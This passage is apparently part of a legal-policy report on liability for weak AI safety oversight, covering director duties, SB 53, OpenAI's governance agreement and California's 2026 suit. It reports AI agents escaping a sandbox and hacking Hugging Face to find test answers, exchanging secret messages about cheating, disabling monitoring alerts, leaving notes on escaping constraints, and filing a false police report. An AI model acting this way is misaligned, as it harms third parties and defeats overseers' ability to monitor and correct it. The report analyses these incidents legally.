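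A case about the software company SolarWinds shows how much the bad-faith requirement protects directors. Russian hackers hid malicious code in a software update. Up to about 18,000 customers installed it, and the hackers then broke into around 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. Shareholders alleged that the committee responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board for 26 months. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed the case. The court considered the reporting poor, but not so poor that it implied bad faith, and the shareholders had not alleged that the directors knowingly let the company break the law.

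The *McDonald's* litigation extended the duty of oversight to officers, the executives who run a company day to day. Shareholders sued David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources, over sexual harassment at the company. In January 2023, the court held that officers must set up ways to get information about their own areas and either deal with warning signs or report them upwards. Like directors, they are liable for poor oversight only if they act in bad faith, according to LexPlug's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation Case Brief*.

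The court still dismissed the shareholders' claims against the directors on 1 March 2023, as the law firm Goodwin (2023) reported. The directors had known about the harassment but had responded to it. The claim against Fairhurst then failed for a procedural reason, as another law firm, Duane Morris (2023), explained. Shareholders in these cases sue on the company's behalf, so they must normally ask the board to sue first. They can skip this step if most of the directors could not decide impartially, for example because they face serious claims themselves. Once the court had dismissed the claims against the directors, the shareholders could no longer rely on this exception.

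At an AI developer, preventing a catastrophe is probably as critical as food safety was at Blue Bell. Directors who never discussed it and had no way of hearing about dangerous test results might be liable. But a board with a safety committee that met a few times a year would probably defeat a claim that it had no oversight system, even if the committee asked weak questions. Shareholders would then have to prove that directors saw a serious warning and deliberately did nothing.

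SB 53 could make such claims easier in two ways. First, directors who knowingly let a developer break its own framework would be letting it break the law, which the SolarWinds shareholders had not alleged of their directors. Second, the act requires large developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and to share these reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Directors who received these reports would find it hard to claim that they had not been warned.

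However, a shareholder claim is a poor way to deal with a stale framework that has harmed nobody. Directors owe damages only if the company has lost money, so in practice this is outcome-based liability. Any damages go to the company, not to the public. A regulator that wanted to act before the company lost money could not use this duty.

### Losing the right to supervise

Regulators can also remove supervisors from their posts. In February 2026, the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), which oversees the country's investment dealers, removed Peter Deeb, the founder of Hampton Securities, from his supervisory post. Deeb was Hampton's "Ultimate Designated Person", responsible for promoting compliance throughout the firm, and for six months in 2020 he was also its acting chief compliance officer.

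CIRO's *Re Deeb and Hampton Securities* (2026) involved both ordinary weak oversight and Deeb's own misconduct. An inspection found six deficiencies that went back several years, and Hampton could not find important supervisory records when the regulator asked for them. The hearing panel found that Deeb had traded a high-risk fund through accounts that gave him improper access to credit, and had kept some trades small to avoid review. The trading led to a C$1.9 million loss, which he personally repaid. When CIRO asked about it, he said he was trading for a client in Abu Dhabi, but the client did not exist.

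Deeb received a C$500,000 fine, had to give up C$1,225,237 in gains and lost his approval as Ultimate Designated Person, according to CIRO (2026). Torys' *Failure to set a "tone from the top"* (2026) describes the decision as a strong message to individuals responsible for compliance. The message is less clear than Torys suggests, because a manager who supervised badly but traded honestly and told CIRO the truth might have received a much lighter sanction. Deeb also applied to Ontario's Capital Markets Tribunal on 20 February 2026 for a review of the decisions, according to CIRO's hearing notice.

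Under CIRO's guidelines, a panel can bar someone from supervising others for a time while letting them do other work. It can bar them from all regulated work if their failings are severe enough to cast doubt on their general fitness. The narrower ban would be a useful sanction at an AI developer, because a rich executive might not notice a $100,000 fine but would notice being barred from approving new models for two years.

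CIRO could revoke Deeb's approval because he needed that approval to begin with, but nobody currently needs a regulator's permission to run an AI company's safety team. To bar AI executives in a similar way, a legislature would have to create such a requirement or let courts disqualify them. The law should also treat personal dishonesty separately from poor supervision. An executive who lied to a regulator about a test would deserve a penalty for the lie, however well she supervised her staff.

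### Governance duties under the frontier AI laws

None of the three American states has copied Britain's rules on named managers. A large developer's framework must cover internal governance, but the laws do not require the developer to name an executive responsible for catastrophic risk. New York's registration statement lists contacts, but being listed does not make someone responsible for what the company does. The main penalties fall on the company, so an executive who ignored a framework would not personally have to pay anything under SB 53.

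A company can still break these laws through weak oversight if its framework is specific about who oversees what. If the framework gives a safety committee the final decision on every release, and the chief executive releases a model without asking the committee, the company has failed to follow the framework. If the framework promises only "appropriate senior oversight", the state would have much weaker grounds for alleging a breach. Illinois's auditors will look at senior people's responsibilities more closely from 2028.

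OpenAI's documents show why the exact promise matters. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the older document makes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, but the new one does not. If that is right, and the new document is the one that counts under SB 53, OpenAI could bypass the advisory group without owing a penalty for breaking its framework.

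The EU code has the most detailed requirements. Signatories must define who oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides independent assurance. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and encourage a culture in which employees can raise concerns. These duties cover all four forms of weak oversight. But the code does not make anyone personally liable, and ignoring it does not in itself breach the AI Act.

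### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI has more specific oversight duties than other developers because of an agreement about its corporate structure. In October 2025, it converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of a nonprofit. California's Attorney General, who supervises charities' assets in the state, agreed not to object to the change, subject to the conditions in their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

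The most important conditions concern the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board. The committee oversees how the for-profit company manages safety when it develops and releases models, and a contract must give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions in this area. The committee can require further safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

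The committee's chair, currently Zico Kolter, may not sit on the for-profit company's board, but can attend all its meetings. He must also receive whatever that board receives about AI safety. But this clause does not oblige managers to tell him about a problem if they never report it to the for-profit board.

By late October 2026, at least one other director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a matching condition. Compliance would have been easy to check, but it is harder to judge whether the committee has an "effective" right of approval or the nonprofit gets the resources it "reasonably requires". The agreement sets no minimum number of staff for the committee.

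Critics already doubted that these protections would be enough when OpenAI announced the new structure. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the company did not respond when asked how it would keep the nonprofit independent. Not For Private Gain reviewed the public evidence in September 2026 and found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had any dedicated staff. About a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the other director. The group also noticed that the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, still did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

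Some evidence favoured OpenAI. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. This suggests the committee has real power, although the public does not know which models it delayed or why. Not For Private Gain is a critic of the restructuring, and a lack of public evidence about staff does not prove that there are none.

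The agreement sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and does not require anyone to have suffered harm. If the Attorney General showed that OpenAI had released a model without giving the committee a chance to object, that alone might establish a breach. The agreement sets no fines, so the state would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, which alleges monitoring failures, relies on other laws instead.

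### When monitoring is weaker than it looks

An authority may also learn that a developer's oversight is weaker than the public had reason to believe. An outside reviewer may notice this first, because it can see documents that the public cannot. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one section of a report that Anthropic had written in August. The review was based only on the report's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change.

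Suppose a review of this kind found that a developer's monitoring was weaker than it had seemed from public evidence. This could breach SB 53 only if the developer had promised better monitoring in its framework or misled the public about it. If the developer had promised and claimed little, its weak monitoring would not breach the act, however worrying it was.

Lawful redactions complicate the question. A developer may have good reasons for hiding examples of how a model got past its monitors, since other people could copy the method. But if it publishes the reassuring examples and removes most of the alarming ones, readers may get a false impression even though every published sentence is true. A court would have to decide whether that made the report misleading and whether the developer had explained the redactions properly.

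The EU's AI Office could act more directly, because it can consider whether the monitoring was adequate for the risk without first finding a false statement. In California, an outside review would mainly give the Attorney General a reason to investigate, and would not prove a breach by itself.

### Hindsight

People who know that an accident happened tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city's precautions against a flood. About three-quarters of those who judged the risk in advance thought it was too small to justify more precautions. Most of those who knew that a flood had followed thought the city had been negligent not to take them. An AI executive receives many warnings, most of which turn out not to matter, but after a disaster investigators will find the one that did.

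This is a serious problem for cases like Abarca's, where the regulator starts with the accident and works backwards. The PRA's test reduces it a little, because his conduct only had to be within the "range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position, not the best possible decision. The evidence reduces it more. SABIS's letter, written before the switch, referred to unfinished tests, so a reader could see that it was weak support for going ahead without knowing about the failure.

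Hindsight bias is also a reason to check oversight before anyone is hurt. An inspector who finds that nobody has read a developer's safety alerts for a month does not know whether one of them will lead to a catastrophe, so the outcome cannot distort her judgement. But if nothing has gone wrong for years, inspectors as well as managers may start to regard a bad habit as harmless.

### Frightening off good candidates

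Personal liability might discourage the people who would do these jobs best. Few people understand both advanced AI and risk management, and those who do can find well-paid work without the threat of a fine. Those who take the jobs might spend more time protecting themselves than improving safety. A company could also make a safety manager responsible for a release that only the chief executive can stop, and then let the manager take the blame.

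How strong this objection is depends on the standard of liability. Strict personal liability for anything a model did would drive sensible people away, since nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. A duty to take reasonable steps is much less frightening, particularly if the fine is about a tenth of a year's income, as Abarca's was. Delaware's bad-faith rule protects directors even more, but it lets careless ones escape liability.

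Liability can also help a conscientious manager. If she could be fined for approving a model without seeing the test results, she has a good reason to refuse, and her colleagues have a reason to take her refusal seriously. This works only if she has enough authority, so a law that made AI executives personally responsible should also require companies to give them staff, information and the power to delay a release. If a company refused to provide these, it would be fairer to penalise the company and whoever made that decision rather than the manager.

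## California's suit against OpenAI over its testing safeguards

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over weak oversight by the company as a whole rather than by any one manager. The case arose from a July test of how well some of OpenAI's most advanced models could hack. For the test, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and ran them in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

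Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face described the breach publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. About 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, took part in the intrusion, according to outside reviews cited in ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

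### Why SB 53 did not clearly require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but most of the types it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the intrusion, or losses close to $1 billion, so those types did not apply.

The item on models that deceive their developer is less clear, because it requires only a materially increased catastrophic risk, not actual harm. KQED reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exemption covers only tests designed to elicit that deception, and OpenAI's was designed to elicit hacking. An independent review found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat, according to POLITICO's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The state could argue that this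 was deception outside the exemption. OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test, even by breaking into another company, is far less serious than killing 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage.

Even a reportable incident would not necessarily have become public, because developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

This gap in the law is serious because a developer is most likely to see dangerous behaviour when it tests a powerful model with the filters off, and outsiders know least about models it has not released. In August, OpenAI asked California for a stricter version of SB 53, though supporting a wider law does not mean admitting that it broke the existing one.

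A simple improvement would be to require a report whenever a model under test reaches an outside computer without permission, even if it does no damage. The state alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Under this wider rule, California could have learned of the access weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but only if OpenAI had noticed it at the time.

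### What the state alleges

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. Around the end of that month, he served a subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The suit names as defendants OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it.

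Some of the allegations concern process. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports the state's claim that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them.

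If OpenAI staff saw an alert and carried on, the state can argue that the company knowingly took the risk. Missing the alert would be poor monitoring, which is easier to prove but less blameworthy. OpenAI has already partly conceded poor monitoring. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reported that, after the attack, the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

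The state also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. A promise of "constant oversight" is fairly easy to check against monitoring records, unlike a statement such as "we take safety seriously," which is too vague to prove false.

The remaining allegations concern outcomes. Besides Hugging Face and the Australian websites, the state alleges that agents broke into software repositories and gained administrator-level access to critical internal systems at OpenAI. It says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to a Vietnamese newspaper report on the complaint, An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

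Bonta called Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound more alike than they may be. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as Hugging Face. According to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), the state disagrees and cites the Australian case.

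The two sides also disagree about the investigation. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. If the state is right, even a regulator with subpoena powers in the company's home state could not find out what happened in most of the incidents. A financial supervisor with routine access to a firm's records would have started from a much stronger position.

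No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. IBTimes UK also describes two claims, one under each of those laws. The suit therefore does not appear to seek SB 53's own penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

The state had good reasons to prefer older laws. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to seek an injunction over bad testing, and its ban on misleading statements by developers covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with their frameworks. The Unfair Competition Law has neither limit. The state also does not have to prove that OpenAI broke a clear promise in its own framework, which was difficult in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

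SB 53 could still matter inside the unfair competition claim, because that law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

### The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance

The Unfair Competition Law protects consumers as well as competitors. It prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Each of these three is a separate ground, so the state needs to prove only one to win.

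| Claim | What the state must show | Is harm necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful practice | The practice broke some other law | Only if the other law requires it |
| Unfair practice | Depends on the court; often that the harm outweighs the practice's usefulness | Usually actual or likely harm |
| Fraudulent practice | The company's statements were likely to deceive the public | No |
| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | Not a completed injury, but more than a remote risk |

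Under the "unlawful" branch, the state can sue over violations of other laws, as California's Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech* (1999). An obvious choice is the state's anti-hacking statute, which a nonprofit had already used against OpenAI in September. But that statute prohibits intentional access without permission, and OpenAI told its models to hack, but not to attack Hugging Face. The state would have to persuade a judge either that the agents' conduct counts as OpenAI's own intentional conduct, or that OpenAI knew enough about earlier escapes to be treated as intending the next one. Both arguments would be difficult. The law has no settled way to assess what a model intended, as a court could with a human employee who did the same thing.

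The "unfair" branch avoids the problem of intent, but California courts disagree about how to test for unfairness. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, others ask whether it conflicts with a policy set by statute, and others use a test like the FTC's, based on substantial injury to consumers. SB 53 might help the state under the second test, because a judge might accept the legislature's finding about "due care" as evidence of public policy, even though the act does not require due care.

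Under the first approach, OpenAI can reasonably argue that its tests were useful. A developer needs to know how dangerous a model is before releasing it, and testing with the filters on could make the model look safer than it is. The state can concede this and still argue that OpenAI could have learned the same things in a better sandbox with somebody watching. The useful comparison is therefore between the careless test and a careful one, which would probably have taken some additional time and money but taught OpenAI almost as much.

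The "fraudulent" branch comes closest to process-based liability. When the Attorney General sues, he does not have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive, or that anyone believed a statement, relied on it or lost money. If OpenAI told the public that it watched its tests constantly and it did not, the claim could succeed even if every agent had stayed in its sandbox. OpenAI could still argue that readers would have understood its statements as general aims, or that ordinary ChatGPT users do not care how the company tests unreleased models. The second argument is weaker now that hundreds of agents have attacked another company.

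The fraud claim, however, would penalize OpenAI for what it said about its procedures, not for the procedures themselves. A developer that tested just as carelessly but promised nothing would have committed no fraud. A victory on this ground alone might lead developers to say less about their procedures, much as penalties for breaking a framework can encourage them to write vague ones.

Public nuisance is an old legal claim that authorities have used against blocked roads and polluted water. In California, a public nuisance must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that careless testing could hurt companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society.

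The state's best precedent is probably *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeal court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. This may be why the state insists that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The paint companies had to pay into a fund for removing the lead. But the lead was already in thousands of homes, while much of what the state fears from OpenAI, such as attacks on hospitals and power grids, has not happened.

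A California appeal court was less receptive to future danger in *Koll-Irvine* (1994), rejecting property owners' private nuisance claim over jet fuel tanks beside an airport because they only feared a future accident. Public nuisance has different rules, and the state can point to actual intrusions as well as fears. Still, OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company did not interfere with a right shared by the whole public. The June intrusion into government health data may help the state more on this point than the better-known attack, although the government was Australia's. Nuisance seems a riskier claim for the state than deception.

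### Counting the violations

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The complaint names two defendants and lists 100 unnamed "Does", a standard way of leaving room to add more later. If each of 80 losses of control counts as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, or $400,000 for the two named ones. The $400,000 is close to the £338,000 that the FCA fined Dinosaur Merchant Bank, a small broker, and would barely affect OpenAI's finances.

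Other ways of counting give very different totals.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each automated action in that attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading assurance | 1 million (an invented figure) | $2.5 billion |

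The statute does not define a violation, so judges decide how to count violations in each case. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, the courts counted individual communications, such as brochures, and found roughly 240,000 violations. At $1,250 each, the penalty came to about $302 million. The deception claim against OpenAI could therefore produce a much larger penalty than the intrusions, if the state can show how many Californians OpenAI's assurances reached. Courts seem much less likely to count each automated action, because the thousands of steps in one attack came from a single decision to run the test.

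To close the $260 million gap in the earlier example, the state would need 104,000 violations by a single defendant. That total is quite possible if the court counts each communication as a violation, though impossible if it counts incidents. Judges must also consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful and how much the defendant owns, so they can award less than the maximum.

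If each reported loss of control added to the penalty, the company with the worst monitoring would pay least. OpenAI searched its own records and told the state about more than 80 cases, while a company that had never looked might have reported three. A court could reduce this problem by giving credit for honest reporting, as the FCA and SRA do, or by counting unsafe tests instead of discovered losses of control.

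The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those sums may be hard to calculate because the model being tested was unreleased and nobody was paying to use it.

### What a judge could order

An injunction may matter more than the money. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards. He also thinks discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened.

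OpenAI will probably argue it has already fixed the problem. It called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and more funding to stop misbehaving agents quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. In September it paused training of its latest models after further cases came to light. Courts issue injunctions to prevent future violations, so a company that has clearly stopped a practice has a good argument against an injunction.

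OpenAI's own disclosures give the state a strong reply. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A judge could reasonably conclude that safeguards adequate in November might not be adequate for a more capable model in March.

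The order would have to be specific, for the reasons the court gave in *LabMD*. A judge could, for example, order OpenAI to check each sandbox for ways out before running tests in it with the filters off, keep a named person on duty with the power to stop the test, and tell the state within 24 hours if an agent reaches an outside system. The judge might also need a technical expert to check compliance and recommend changes as models improve.

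OpenAI and the state could agree on similar terms in a settlement. That would bring changes sooner, but the public might never see the evidence.

### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, which partly supports him. But his statement combines several possible defences, and none of them is very strong.

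Being singled out is rarely a defence. A speeding driver still owes the fine even if the police did not stop faster drivers, unless they chose her for an unlawful reason. Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, so California may take further action.

A second possible defence is that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors. American courts treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios. Most tugs did not carry them, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. That was a negligence case, but the reasoning applies easily to a test of whether a practice is unfair.

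The third is that nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model behave reliably. This is true, and it would be a good answer to a suit over the models' misbehavior. But the state's complaint is mainly that OpenAI did not contain and watch models it expected to misbehave, and the difficulty of making models reliable does not excuse that. If every major laboratory had identified the problem, it is also harder for OpenAI to claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

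How foreseeable the hack was should depend on evidence from before July. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta noted OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This proves little, because a company can expect such attacks in general without knowing that its own sandbox has a hole. A record showing that a manager had already seen agents escape would be much better evidence.

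None of these defences answers the deception claim. If OpenAI falsely promised constant oversight, problems at Anthropic and Meta do not make the promise true.

### Other authorities and the nonprofits

The attorneys general of fifteen other states, including Iowa, Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, had already written to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 3 August 2026 (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including any internal concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop evaluations of advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely.

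The letter cited press reports of several warning signs. An agent had apparently left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. In earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the amount of data. If OpenAI's records confirm these reports, they would be much stronger evidence of weak oversight than the attack itself. The attorneys general wrote only that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, and their request to stop the tests was not a court order. The letter's main legal effect is that OpenAI could face sanctions in a later lawsuit if it destroys relevant evidence.

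The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation, which could take years. Major AI companies have also signed a White House agreement on responsible development, but it is not binding.

Hugging Face, which had the clearest claim for damages, indicated that it would not take legal action, and in September Nvidia announced an agreement to buy it. This illustrates Shavell's point that the threat of damages is weak when victims do not sue. Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), told POLITICO that he then decided it was important that "somebody do it". LASST sued OpenAI on 29 September and asked for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI said the suit was completely without merit.

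To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST must have lost money or property, a requirement that has applied to private plaintiffs since 2004 but does not apply to the Attorney General. According to ABC News, LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident. It does not claim that anyone hacked it. The diversion of resources may be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can lose money or property by spending staff time on countering an unfair practice that threatens its mission. But time spent only on preparing a lawsuit does not count, which could be a difficulty for a group of legal advocates.

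On 12 November, four other nonprofits filed a broader suit, with Whitmer among their lawyers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. Its co-plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The plaintiffs allege, among other incidents, that an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and that another bypassed a paywall to access Georgia's vote count data.

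These plaintiffs are seeking court orders rather than money, and private plaintiffs could not collect the law's civil penalties anyway. Their suit is a better test than California's of whether the whole industry's practice is unlawful, but it may be harder to win, because the nonprofits must establish their own losses and link each company's conduct to those losses.

### Process-based liability after an outcome

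California's suit cannot cleanly test whether a state can penalise bad procedure alone, because there was also an outcome, the Hugging Face intrusion. The judge will know about the intrusion when deciding whether OpenAI's sandbox was good enough, and may find it hard to imagine how the sandbox looked in June. The intrusion is also evidence, because it shows that the environment was not isolated, just as an accident at work usually shows that there was a risk.

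The legal ground for a ruling would therefore matter more than who wins. If the state won only on the "unlawful" branch, by borrowing the anti-hacking law, liability would depend on the intrusion, and a developer whose equally careless test had stayed contained would face little risk. A ruling that the promise of constant oversight was false would also apply to that developer if it had made the same promise. A ruling that the testing was unfair because it exposed the public to an unreasonable risk would apply most broadly, since it would not depend on what the developer had promised.

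The way a court counts violations could reveal just as much about what it is penalising. Suppose OpenAI ran 500 tests in the same inadequate sandbox, and agents escaped in 80 of them. A court that found 80 violations would be penalising the escapes, while one that found 500 would be penalising the decision to run each test without proper safeguards, including the 420 tests in which no agent escaped.

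## What a process failure proves in a claim for damages

The penalties go to the state, however a court counts violations. To get damages, a person injured by an AI model has to prove much more than a bad procedure.

Suppose a developer updates its model, making it much better at finding security holes, but leaves its safety framework unchanged. A criminal uses the new model to shut down a hospital's computers. One patient's operation starts six hours late, and she suffers a permanent injury that will cost her $2 million. Her lawyers then discover that the framework was a year out of date.

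### Why an out-of-date framework is not enough

To win in negligence, the patient must prove duty, breach, causation and harm. Only the harm is easy to prove here.

The developer will probably deny that it owed the patient a duty, because she never used its model and a criminal carried out the attack. OpenAI has made a similar argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The patient's argument is better if she complains about the testing and release of the model rather than the lack of a warning. California generally expects everyone to take reasonable care not to endanger others, and a developer whose framework discusses AI-assisted hacking can hardly call such hacking unforeseeable.

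Many other victims of the attack would get nothing. A café that lost a week's customers because the hospital closed has lost only money, and negligence law usually does not compensate for that unless the claimant also suffered injury or property damage. California's Supreme Court applied this rule to local businesses after a gas leak near Los Angeles (*Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, 2019).

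The patient must also show that the developer was careless, and an outdated document does not prove this if staff were taking good precautions that nobody had written down. But her biggest problem will probably be proving causation.

### One injury, three answers on causation

A court would ask what would have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care. The patient normally has to show that she would more likely than not have escaped injury.

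| If the framework had been up to date | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It would have changed the decision to release | It would have banned release until a filter blocked hacking requests, and the filter would have stopped this criminal | She can prove causation |
| It might have changed the decision | It would have sent the question to a safety committee, which had a 40% chance of delaying the release | She loses, though a 60% chance would have been enough |
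| It could not have changed the decision | Staff had already added the best available filter and had only forgotten to describe it | She loses |

In the first case, the best evidence would be how the company treated its earlier models. If three of them failed a similar test and the company held back all three, a jury could reasonably infer that it would have held back this one.

The second case is harsh because the patient recovers either everything or nothing. She would receive the full $2 million if there were a 60% chance that the developer's carelessness caused her injury, but nothing if the chance were 40%. Some American states let medical patients claim for a lost chance, which would give her 40% of her loss, or $800,000, but a California appeal court rejected that approach in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991).

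Much depends on how the claimant's lawyers describe the breach. If they allege that the developer failed to update its framework, it can reply that an update would not have stopped the hacker. They would do better to allege that it released a much more capable model without new tests, and to use the outdated framework as evidence that nobody had considered the new risk. The developer might still argue that the hacker would otherwise have used a competitor's model, which could defeat the claim if the evidence supported it.

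California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. For example, if a developer's agents escaped from a test and damaged a hospital's computers, the developer could not escape liability by saying that the agents had acted on their own.

AB 316 does not make developers strictly liable. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly to blame. The act therefore makes developers' own conduct more important, including how they tested the model and who oversaw it.

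### Breaking one's own policy

If the patient can prove causation, a process failure can help her claim in several ways, most simply as evidence that the developer was careless.

Courts disagree about how much a defendant's own rules prove. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), about a collision with a police car, California's Supreme Court let the jury consider the police department's safety rules as evidence, but not as a binding standard. Indiana's Supreme Court was more cautious in *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), after a customer slipped on a puddle. The trial judge had told the jury that the store's manuals tended to show what Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary care. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may ask its staff to be more careful than the law requires.

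Indiana's rule avoids giving developers another reason to write vague frameworks. California's approach seems a reasonable compromise because it lets a jury hear that a developer promised outside tests and skipped them, and still decide that a careful company could have omitted them.

A developer that followed its framework might argue that it did as much as its competitors. This helps, but common practice is not a complete defence, as the court held against tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. The argument is especially weak when most competitors' frameworks are vague too.

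California law prevents claimants from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, and other states have similar rules. A developer therefore has little legal reason to leave its framework out of date during a lawsuit for fear that an update would look like an admission of negligence.

### Breaking a safety statute

Breaking a statute can itself establish carelessness. American lawyers call this negligence per se. In California, a violation creates a presumption that the defendant was careless if four conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to SB 53 for the hospital patient and for the family of someone killed in a much larger disaster.

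| Condition | The hospital patient | The family of one of 60 people killed by a chemical weapon that a model helped to make |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant violated a statute | Yes, if it published no report for the new model or broke its framework | Yes, in the same circumstances |
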